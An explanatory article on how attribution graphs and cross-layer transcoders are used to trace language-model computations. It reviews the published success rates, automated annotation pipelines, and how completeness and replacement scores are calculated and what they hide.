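# How much of a language model's behaviour attribution graphs explain

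## What an attribution graph is and what it would mean for one to explain a behaviour

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce one piece of its output. Its nodes stand for parts of the model that were active on a particular prompt, and its edges show how much each part contributed to the next and to the output. The graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe what goes on inside neural networks in terms a person can follow. A model's internal workings come from training rather than design, so its developers cannot look up how it reached an answer. If a model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, they cannot tell from the answer whether it worked out that the state is Texas or memorised the pairing of the two cities.

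The current method dates from March 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs and measures how well they work, mostly on 18L, an 18-layer research model. 18L was only pretrained, so it learned to predict text but had none of the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, released in October 2024, that was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Most of the scores in the two papers therefore describe 18L, while most of the well-known examples describe Haiku.

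Other groups have since rebuilt the method for models whose weights anyone can download. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the website Neuronpedia lets people draw graphs without writing code. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used the library to study five Qwen-3 models.

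### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces its output one token at a time. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn adds information to this list. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, and each head computes a set of weights, called an attention pattern, that determines which earlier tokens it takes information from. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use many neurons to process information within one position. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

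Listing the active neurons and what each one stands for rarely explains a language model's output, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that a single neuron helps represent many concepts.

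To get around this, researchers train an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity in terms of features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as the word "digital" or basketball. Researchers label each feature after training by looking at the snippets of text on which it was most active and the output tokens it promotes.

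The labels can be wrong. They are unusually easy to check for two-digit addition, because researchers can plot a feature's activity on every possible problem. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels they had based on text snippets alone. For example, they had labelled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. Researchers can't plot every possible case for features that concern refusals or unfamiliar names, so those labels are probably even less accurate.

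### From the original model to its replacement

The auxiliary network behind most attribution graphs is a transcoder. It receives the same input as an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce that layer's output by adding up the contributions of a small number of active features. Training rewards a close match and few active features, but it doesn't directly reward readable ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. Researchers hope that sparsity will make the features readable, but they have to check whether it does.

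A transcoder's dictionary size is the total number of features it has learned. The largest dictionary for 18L had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, of which 235 were active on an average token.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reproduces the output of a single MLP layer, so a whole model needs one for every layer. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Both Anthropic papers use CLTs for their main results. CLTs have a more complicated design because models often repeat and strengthen the same signal over many layers, and PLTs need a separate feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the PLT graph contained a length-seven path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed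 them all into features at layer 1.

The shorter graph is much easier to read but further from the structure of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also observed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another in a chain, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If this exchange takes place in the model, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of how the model works.

The replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces all its MLP layers with transcoder features. It can run on its own, but errors in one layer feed into the next and grow, so it often outputs a different token from the original model.

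Researchers close this gap for a single prompt by building a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the reconstruction error, which is the difference between what the MLP layer computed and what the transcoder reproduced, at every layer and token position. They then add each error back where it arose, and fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors used for normalisation at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, but Hanna and Ameisen note that this holds only for that prompt, because the recorded errors are specific to it.

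The error terms guarantee the exact match on every prompt, so the match is no evidence that anyone has understood the model. Suppose an MLP layer computes the value 10 and the transcoder outputs 9. The error is 1, and adding it back gives 10. If the transcoder outputs only 2, the error is 8 and the sum is again 10. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing and always returned zero would match exactly, because the error terms would supply the MLP layers' entire output. How much of the computation the errors carry varies from prompt to prompt.

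An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, each of which carries the reconstruction error at one layer and token. With the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each edge is one of these contributions. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them, so anyone tracing a path back from the output has to stop on reaching one.

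Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings, the remaining nodes account for about 80% of the influence, but there can still be hundreds of them, connected by tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group features that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes and treat each supernode as a single step.

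Researchers group features into supernodes partly because features tend to be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered every kind of group they needed, so they did it by hand. An algorithm and then a person therefore select what appears in the simple diagrams that most readers see, and the person uses a good deal of judgement.

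### A worked example: completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its abbreviation. 18L's tokenizer marks capital letters with a special Caps Lock token, so "DAG" is the single token "dag" and one graph can cover it.

The graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" promote features for saying a D in the right position, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt, where the letter features are active. The paths continue from there to "say DAG" features, partly through a group of "say DA_" features, and the "say DAG" features raise the probability of the output token. Each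 group of features also has a direct edge to the output. Other features, active inside an acronym or on an N that begins one, contribute too, because the model has to produce an abbreviation and account for the N already there.

Each of these steps is a supernode. The one for "Digital" consists of three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Those differences don't matter on this prompt, because the only relevant fact about the word is that it starts with a D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

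The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the attention heads attend to, which a graph with fixed attention patterns cannot show. The example is otherwise clean, but the graph only traces information from three words to the output and doesn't show why the attention heads fetched it from those words.

Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graph with interventions, which change a feature's activity in the original model to check whether the effect matches the graph's prediction. They suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicted. But suppressing the "say _A" group had only a minor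 effect on the output until they made the intervention five times as strong. They attribute this partly to the group's size, since it contains one feature and the group for the letter D contains six.

### Three questions about a graph

The acronym graph covers one token on one prompt. A behaviour, such as forming acronyms or adding numbers, spans many prompts, so a single graph does not describe it in general. For this reason, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. To learn that, researchers have to study many related prompts and work out what they have in common.

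Whether even a single graph explains its one token depends on what counts as an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish between a graph's interpretability, its sufficiency and its mechanistic faithfulness. The evidence on attribution graphs addresses three similar questions, which need different kinds of study.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their own success rate in terms of whether a researcher learned something satisfying from the graph. This criterion comes closest to what people ordinarily want from an explanation, but it depends on personal judgement. The people judging have usually built the tools, chosen the prompts and drawn the supernodes themselves, and they can find an account satisfying even if it is false.

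The completeness score and the replacement score measure, in slightly different ways, the share of influence on the output that avoids error nodes. A computer can calculate both for thousands of graphs without anyone reading them. Both scores count influence as accounted for when it runs through a feature, even if no one can say what the feature means. They also describe the local replacement model, so a high score doesn't show that the original model works in the same way.

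*Does the original model respond to interventions as the graph predicts?* Šekrst and Geld argue that a graph is only a hypothesis until someone has tested this, because the graph directly explains the substitute model and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful. In their example, the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from the transcoder, but the intervention was made on the original model, so the effects predicted by a badly mistaken graph would tend not to appear. The test is limited because researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and look at the direction of the effect, whereas the graph makes much finer predictions about individual features.

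A graph can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which the right answer is known. The original model takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on data in which one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appeared repeatedly. The transcoder learned a feature that recognises this list and produces the whole output at once. Training encouraged this because it penalised active features, and this solution needed only one instead of three.

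A graph drawn for that list would be easy to read and leave little for the error nodes to carry, but it would wrongly predict how the original model responds to a change in the input. The graph would show a single feature with an obvious meaning leading from the input to the output. This transcoder feature ties all three outputs to all three inputs. In the original model, which does not treat the list as special, lowering the first number slightly changes only the first number in the output.

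A replacement model lacks mechanistic faithfulness when it reaches the same output as the original by different steps. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different procedures. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model that computes a logical formula, a cross-layer transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. An attribution graph built from such a transcoder would look simpler than the computation it is supposed to describe.

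Conversely, a graph may contain a path that is correct as far as it goes, even when error nodes leave much of what produced the output unexplained. The graphs in Ameisen and colleagues' case studies contained error nodes, but interventions still typically confirmed the mechanisms the researchers had identified.

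## Researchers' reports of how often a graph gives insight

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, wrote that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they added that the share was difficult to quantify precisely. This is the best-known estimate of how often the method works, and no one seems to have published a newer one for any model.

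### What the one-quarter figure leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues do not say how many prompts they tried. Five successes in 20 attempts and 100 in 400 both come to a quarter. Even if the prompts were a random sample, the first result would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 10% to almost 50%, while the second would narrow the range to about 21% to 29%.

They also don't say how they chose the prompts, which could have made the figure too high or too low. Researchers looking for case studies tend to try prompts they expect to be interesting and manageable, which would raise the success rate. But they have little reason to try dull prompts, such as the first half of a stock phrase, and leaving those out could lower the rate, since some may be very easy to trace. The first effect is probably larger, because Lindsey and colleagues say they focused on prompts simple enough to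 avoid the worst problems with error nodes, and much of what people ask of a language model is longer and messier.

The paper does not identify who judged the graphs or give criteria for "satisfying", so two careful readers could disagree about the same graph. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Texas connect "Dallas" to "Austin". One reader might be satisfied to learn that the model identifies the state first, while another might want to know how it gets from a state to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have studied single steps of recall in more depth than the graphs allow.

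Lindsey and colleagues also judged that the graphs had revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they called this judgement subjective because they had not registered their hypotheses in advance or run a blinded comparison. In the case studies, they chose their feature labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not redraw a diagram to fit the results. This makes the individual findings more credible, but not the success rate, which depends on how they classified the prompts they did not publish.

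Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful case studies "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model", so the figure does not mean that graphs explain a quarter of what the model does. They also call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They offer the cases as evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, and make no claim about how common it is. For instance, they found features for planned words in about half of the rhyming poems they studied, but could not tell whether Haiku had not planned the others or the transcoder had not learned the features.

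This ambiguity matters when someone uses the graphs to check a model for hidden problems. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an answer came from a worrying mechanism, and that a graph would reveal such a mechanism, if present, a quarter of the time. If the graph shows nothing worrying, the probability falls only to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that a failure to find problems would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

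### The published list of failures

Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which their method fails to give insight:

- The model's reasoning does not come down to a single crucial token.
- The prompt is long. They had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens.
- The model goes through a long chain of internal steps.
- The prompt is unusual, because it concerns something obscure or uses obfuscated language.
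- The question is why the model did *not* do something, such as refuse a harmful request.
- The output copies a word from earlier in the text.

Several of these situations are routine. A hundred tokens is less than a page of text, and people regularly give models whole documents. A reply of several paragraphs has hundreds of output tokens, each with its own graph, and the decision a reader cares about often isn't made at any single token. A success rate measured on short prompts with one decisive token is therefore weak evidence of how often graphs give insight in this kind of use.

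The list doesn't include the number of failures under each heading, so it is impossible to work out how much solving one problem, such as the limit on prompt length, would raise the success rate. The headings overlap too, since long prompts tend to require more internal steps. Ameisen and colleagues also give no number for another limitation, reporting only that the fixed attention patterns left their graphs "essentially useless" in "many cases".

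### The joint review of August 2025

In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, published five months after the original papers, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode assessed how well the method had worked for researchers outside the original team. They reported that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. The graphs were generally sensible, although they had some uninterpretable components and missing pieces.

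The mechanisms were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, which the review links to the models' small size. Goodfire studied how GPT-2, a model from 2019, continues the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others promoted them whatever the year. The researchers also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. They could interpret these features, but their account differed somewhat from that of an earlier study of the same behaviour. The review suggests that the features are narrow probably because of how transcoders are trained. If so, part of what the researchers read in the graph describes the transcoder more than GPT-2.

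The review also reports that "in many cases" there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits, and gives no rate of success or failure. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, but nobody recorded how many of them gave insight.

The review is good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic and on models anyone can inspect. It is weaker as an independent assessment, because its first two authors were also lead or core contributors to both original papers and several others had built the tools under review.

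### How much depends on the reader

How often a graph gives insight depends partly on the reader's skill and patience. Lindsey and colleagues write that when the method works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking the result with interventions can take longer. These times are for researchers who regularly use the graphs and have an interactive interface built for reading them. Lindsey and colleagues say the raw graphs are not particularly useful without such an interface.

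One or two hours is a long time to spend on a single token. Lindsey and colleagues add that for longer or more complex prompts, understanding a graph "can be out of reach entirely". Some of their failures may therefore have come from graphs that contained the answer but were too large for anyone to find it.

People reading a graph spend much of their time labelling features and grouping them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human ones more reliable. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, and left readers to judge this. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for. They deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics.

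The twelve "during" prompts show why this work is hard to speed up. They had no active feature in common, so a reader who has identified the "say during" features on one prompt may face a different set on the next and have to group them again. Ameisen and colleagues also found that features became less general as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary would probably be easier to read, but it would capture less of the model's computation and leave more to the error nodes.

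Researchers still do much of the analysis of attribution graphs by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that handles images and text, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

### Automated reading

If language models could label and group the features, researchers could read many more graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried perhaps the simplest way to do this. They drew graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five snippets of text and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then sorted the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigned the rest in batches, and finally merged duplicates and dropped irrelevant groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents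 for one with 585 features.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for human-made supernodes and 81% to 83% for automatic ones of similar size, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second test, it had to identify the text snippets on which the supernode's features were active. It succeeded about 82% of the time for both kinds of supernode, compared with 50% for guessing.

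Supernodes score higher on these tests when their members resemble one another, which is not always what a reader needs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how 18L names Michael Jordan's sport, they put a feature in the Michael Jordan supernode that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. It belonged there because of what it did on that prompt. A supernode like this would probably score badly even if it were correct. High scores can also mislead, because automated interpretability scores for features can be similar whether the model has been trained or has random weights, according to a finding by Heap and colleagues that Birardi and Paulo (2026) cite in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

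Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared human and automatic descriptions more directly in *ADAG*. They ran their pipeline, ADAG, on graphs of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder. It groups neurons by the prompt tokens that activate them and the output tokens they promote. One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour, so a perfect description would score 1.

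On questions about state capitals, human descriptions of eight groups of neurons scored an average of 0.779 for what activates the neurons, and ADAG's averaged 0.774. For the effect on the output, the human descriptions averaged 0.648 and ADAG's 0.812. ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score, so some of its lead may come from having more attempts. It did much worse than people on some groups. For example, the human description of what activates the "say Austin" neurons scored 0.665, and ADAG's scored 0.437. The pipeline still needs some human judgement, because Arora and colleagues choose the number of groups by hand.

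#### Do the automatic groups work in the model?

A group's description can be accurate even if the group doesn't affect the model's answer. Patel and colleagues tested for this effect on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding the state that contains a city before naming that state's capital. Their pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two of the others, and in the last one the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

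The 97% is not comparable to the one-quarter figure for Haiku, because Patel and colleagues chose one of the best-understood behaviours in the field and knew in advance which step they were looking for. When they tried the pipeline on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

Birardi and Paulo's method for grouping features tests each feature on four or five extra prompts that vary the concepts in the original. They first released a version of it in 2025. A feature that seems to respond to "is" may turn out to be active before "capital" in many different sentences, which suggests that it promotes "capital". Fixed rules then assign each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A human annotation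 of the same prompt placed 21 features into five supernodes.

To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo used the kind of swap that had changed Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They first tried to make the model answer "Austin" for each of the other 49 states. The swap worked for 40 states with the automatic supernodes, 38 with the human-made ones, and none with random sets of features. Human annotations existed only for the Texas graph, so both conditions used automatic supernodes for the other states, and the comparison tests only the Texas half of each swap.

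They then ran swaps between all pairs of states and on three other kinds of question. Success varied widely:

| Question | Pairs tested | Success with automatic supernodes | Success with random features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
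| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of supernodes and searched for an intervention strength that worked, so these are best-case figures. The random sets went through the same kind of search and mostly failed, so the search alone can't account for the results. The method worked four times as often on books as on paintings, even though all four kinds of question ask the model to recall one fact and use it to find another, so its results on state capitals are a poor guide to how it would do on an arbitrary prompt.

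#### Searching for new mechanisms

Automation could also help researchers look for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Patel and colleagues collected 1,000 snippets of one or two sentences from Wikipedia, leaving out those whose next token was a common function word or too easy to predict. Their pipeline annotated the graph for each snippet, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed the ten graphs that remained after filtering and found two interesting.

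One graph came from the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active even though the text does not mention water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. But roads often follow rivers and "North Fork" is a common river name, so the features could have helped to predict "Fork" without any plan for the following words. In the other graph, features for several categories of Academy Award were active at once, each supporting a different continuation.

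Two in 1,000 is not a success rate, because the aim was to find surprising graphs and nobody read the 990 that the filter rejected. Still, only two of the ten that passed the filter held up. Either surprising graphs are rare in ordinary prose or language models are not yet good at recognising them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### What a sound estimate would need

To measure a reliable success rate, researchers would need to randomly sample prompts from a defined set, such as everyday conversations with an assistant. They would also need to choose the output tokens before seeing the graphs, because otherwise they could pick the ones that are easiest to explain.

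The researchers would also need to set the criteria for success before drawing any graphs. They could replace "satisfying" with a test that other people can check, such as whether a reader's account predicts how the model responds to a particular change in the prompt. Several people, including some who did not help build the tools, would read each graph independently, and the researchers would report how often the readers agreed. The study could also include some graphs with shuffled feature labels. If readers found those equally satisfying, their satisfaction would be little evidence that a graph gives insight.

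Such a study would need around 400 prompts to measure a rate of about a quarter to within four percentage points. If three people read each graph and each reading takes one to two hours, the reading would take between 1,200 and 2,400 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. A language model could annotate all 400 graphs for about $20, at the 5 cents per graph that Patel and colleagues report for heavily pruned graphs. People would still have to read a random sample of the graphs to find out how often the model's annotations were right.

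## Measuring how much of a graph runs through error nodes

Computed scores avoid most of this reading. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two, the completeness score and the replacement score. Both run from 0 to 1 and are higher when readable nodes carry more of the influence. They used the scores to compare transcoder designs and to find prompts on which the method does badly, but wrote that they don't treat them as fundamental quantities to optimise.

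### How to calculate the scores

An edge in an attribution graph can have a positive or negative weight, because a node can raise or lower the activity of a later one. The first step in computing both scores is to take the absolute value of every weight, which removes this distinction, and then scale the weights entering each node so that they sum to 1. These scaled weights form a matrix, A, in which each row shows what share of one node's input comes from each of the others.

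A contains only direct influence. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. A² contains the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding these matrices gives the influence through paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here, I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum ends because edges only run forwards, so no path can revisit a node. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

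Suppose a small graph has one prompt token, two features (F1 and F2) and one output. The table shows where each node gets its input, after the division by the total:

| Node | From the token | From F1 | From F2 | From error nodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 | 1.0 | – | – | 0 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |
| Output | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Two paths lead from the token to the output. The path through F1 alone has a strength of 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20, and the path through F1 and then F2 has a strength of 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The replacement score is their sum, 0.62. Error nodes account for the other 0.38, of which 0.10 reaches the output directly and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 passes through F2. The replacement score and the error nodes' share always add up to 1, because prompt tokens and error nodes are the only nodes without inputs, so every path traced backwards ends at one or the other.

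The completeness score is an average over the nodes that have inputs. The share of input from readable nodes is 0.9 for the output, 0.6 for F2 and 1.0 for F1. The output has a weight of 1 in the average, and each feature's weight is its influence on the output, which is 0.7 for F2 and 0.2 + 0.42 = 0.62 for F1:

(1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 1.0) ÷ (1 + 0.7 + 0.62) = 1.94 ÷ 2.32 ≈ 0.84

Both scores can be understood in terms of a random walk backwards through the graph from the output, with each step chosen in proportion to the shares. The replacement score is the probability that the walk reaches the prompt without hitting an error node. The completeness score is the proportion of steps, over many such walks, that land on a readable node.

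Long paths therefore lower the replacement score much faster than the completeness score, because each extra step is another chance to reach an error node. If every node got 10% of its input from error nodes, the completeness score would be 0.9 however long the paths were. The replacement score would be 0.81 if all paths had two steps, 0.59 if they had five, and 0.35 if they had ten.

The two scores also differ in how they treat a path that a reader can follow only part of the way. Most of the error in the small graph enters at F2. A reader could still see that F2 drives the output and that F1 contributes to F2, but not the rest of F2's input. The replacement score counts all the influence from the error node feeding F2 as unexplained, while the completeness score gives credit for the readable step from F2 to the output. A graph with a high completeness score and a low replacement score may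 therefore show the last few steps before the output but little of how they follow from the prompt.

### What absolute values hide

Because the scores use absolute values, they can make an error node look less important than it is. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node. Its total input is 2, and the error node supplies half of that. Without the error node, the feature might not be active. But the absolute values add up to 10, so the error node's share is only 10%. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, which would give the error node a share of about 17%.

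Two error nodes that contribute +5 and −5 to a feature cancel out, but each still counts as a large source of influence. A replacement score of 0.62 means that 62% of the graph's total influence, positive and negative, goes back to the prompt through readable nodes. It doesn't mean that those nodes account for 62% of the output token's probability.

### The first results, for 18L and Haiku

In one of the 2025 tests, Ameisen and colleagues ran 18L's replacement model without adding back the errors that error nodes represent, and let the attention layers compute their own patterns. With the largest dictionary, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The prompts were excerpts from a public dataset of the kind of text used in pretraining.

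The researchers measured the 50% only on tokens that 18L predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens, so it is not an estimate for ordinary text. The replacement model would probably match more of the confident predictions, so leaving them out made the test harder, though leaving out wrong predictions may have made it easier.

The test is also strict, since a single early error can change the final token even when most of the computation is right.

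Reconstruction error measures more directly how well the transcoder imitates the MLP layers. The normalised error averaged about 11.5% for the largest 18L dictionary and 21.7% for the largest Haiku dictionary. Haiku's dictionary had three times as many features, and more than two and a half times as many were active on an average token, but its error was nearly twice as high. Larger models therefore seem harder to imitate, so scores measured on 18L may be higher than the well-known graphs of Haiku would get.

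These percentages are also based on squared errors, which makes them look small. A squared error of 11.5% corresponds to an error roughly a third as large as the output the transcoder is trained to reproduce, and 21.7% corresponds to one almost half as large. An error affects a later feature only to the extent that the feature responds to the error's direction, so the share of influence from error nodes can be larger or smaller than the reconstruction error.

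#### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for an example prompt that 18L completes with "telephone". Each type of transcoder had 10 million features:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so a typical node in either graph gets about a fifth of its input from error nodes. The replacement scores differ much more because the paths differ in length. The two scores' definitions imply that a random walk back from the output takes about two steps on average in the cross-layer graph and about three in the per-layer graph. On another prompt, an analogy between countries and capitals, the average path length from the prompt to the output was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one.

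Some of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore not reflect better understanding. Its features can write directly to much later layers, so errors can enter at fewer points. Neither score penalises a transcoder for skipping steps. If the original model takes the intermediate steps, as it may with the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features, leaving them out makes the graph less accurate but still raises its replacement score.

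The researchers also averaged both scores over 260 prompts, and used no more because graphs take a lot of compute to generate. They plotted the averages without stating the values in the text, but report that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement. Larger dictionaries also brought large gains, though each increase in size helped less than the one before. The largest dictionaries showed signs of being slightly less faithful to the original model under intervention.

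### Better imitation doesn't always give better graphs

In August 2025, the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues reported tests of many transcoder designs on GPT-2 and further tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. For GPT-2, they gave the designs roughly equal numbers of parameters, trained each on 100 million tokens and calculated replacement scores on 260 curated prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, although the review described the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse".

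Within a single design, lower reconstruction error usually went with a higher replacement score, but this relationship didn't hold between designs. Skip connections add a direct linear route from a transcoder's input to its output, alongside the features. In the review's tests, they reduced the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders at the same number of active features, but didn't improve replacement scores on GPT-2.

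This is probably because the input to each layer already contains errors from earlier layers, and a skip connection passes them on. Everything the skip connection carries counts in the transcoder's favour when reconstruction error is measured, but only the part that comes from earlier features does so in the replacement score, where the rest counts as error. On Llama, skip connections helped somewhat overall, though less than a cross-layer transcoder did.

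The researchers also fine-tuned per-layer transcoders with skip connections all together, to bring the replacement model's next-token probabilities closer to GPT-2's. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The reconstruction error stayed almost the same, at about 0.23, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

The fall is small, and the researchers suggest that a different balance between the training goals might have avoided it. But it shows that a replacement model can get better at predicting the original model's output while its graphs become slightly harder to trace. So raising the 50% match for 18L would not necessarily have produced better graphs.

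Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), who built the open-source library *CLT-Forge* for training cross-layer transcoders, report that training transcoders directly for a high replacement score led to unstable and noisy results. They train for a low reconstruction error instead, as a proxy for that score. Their transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP layers' outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95.

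### Results for an 8-billion-parameter model

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, published in November 2026, measured both scores on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained four cross-layer transcoders, each with 32,768 features for each of the model's 36 layers, or about 1.2 million in total. The transcoders differ in how they decide which features are active:

- *JumpReLU*, the method in the original Anthropic work, gives each feature its own threshold and uses a training penalty to limit how many are active.
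- *Per-Layer TopK* keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer.
- *Cross-Layer TopK* keeps the 360 strongest features across the whole model, so it can use more of them in some layers than in others.
- *Cross-Layer BatchTopK* shares its limit across all the tokens in a training batch as well as all the layers, and switches to fixed thresholds after training.

Despite its name, Per-Layer TopK is a cross-layer transcoder, because its features still write to all later layers. The comparison therefore says nothing about the gap between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. The researchers tested all four on the same 100 prompts:

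| Design | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.894 | 0.577 |

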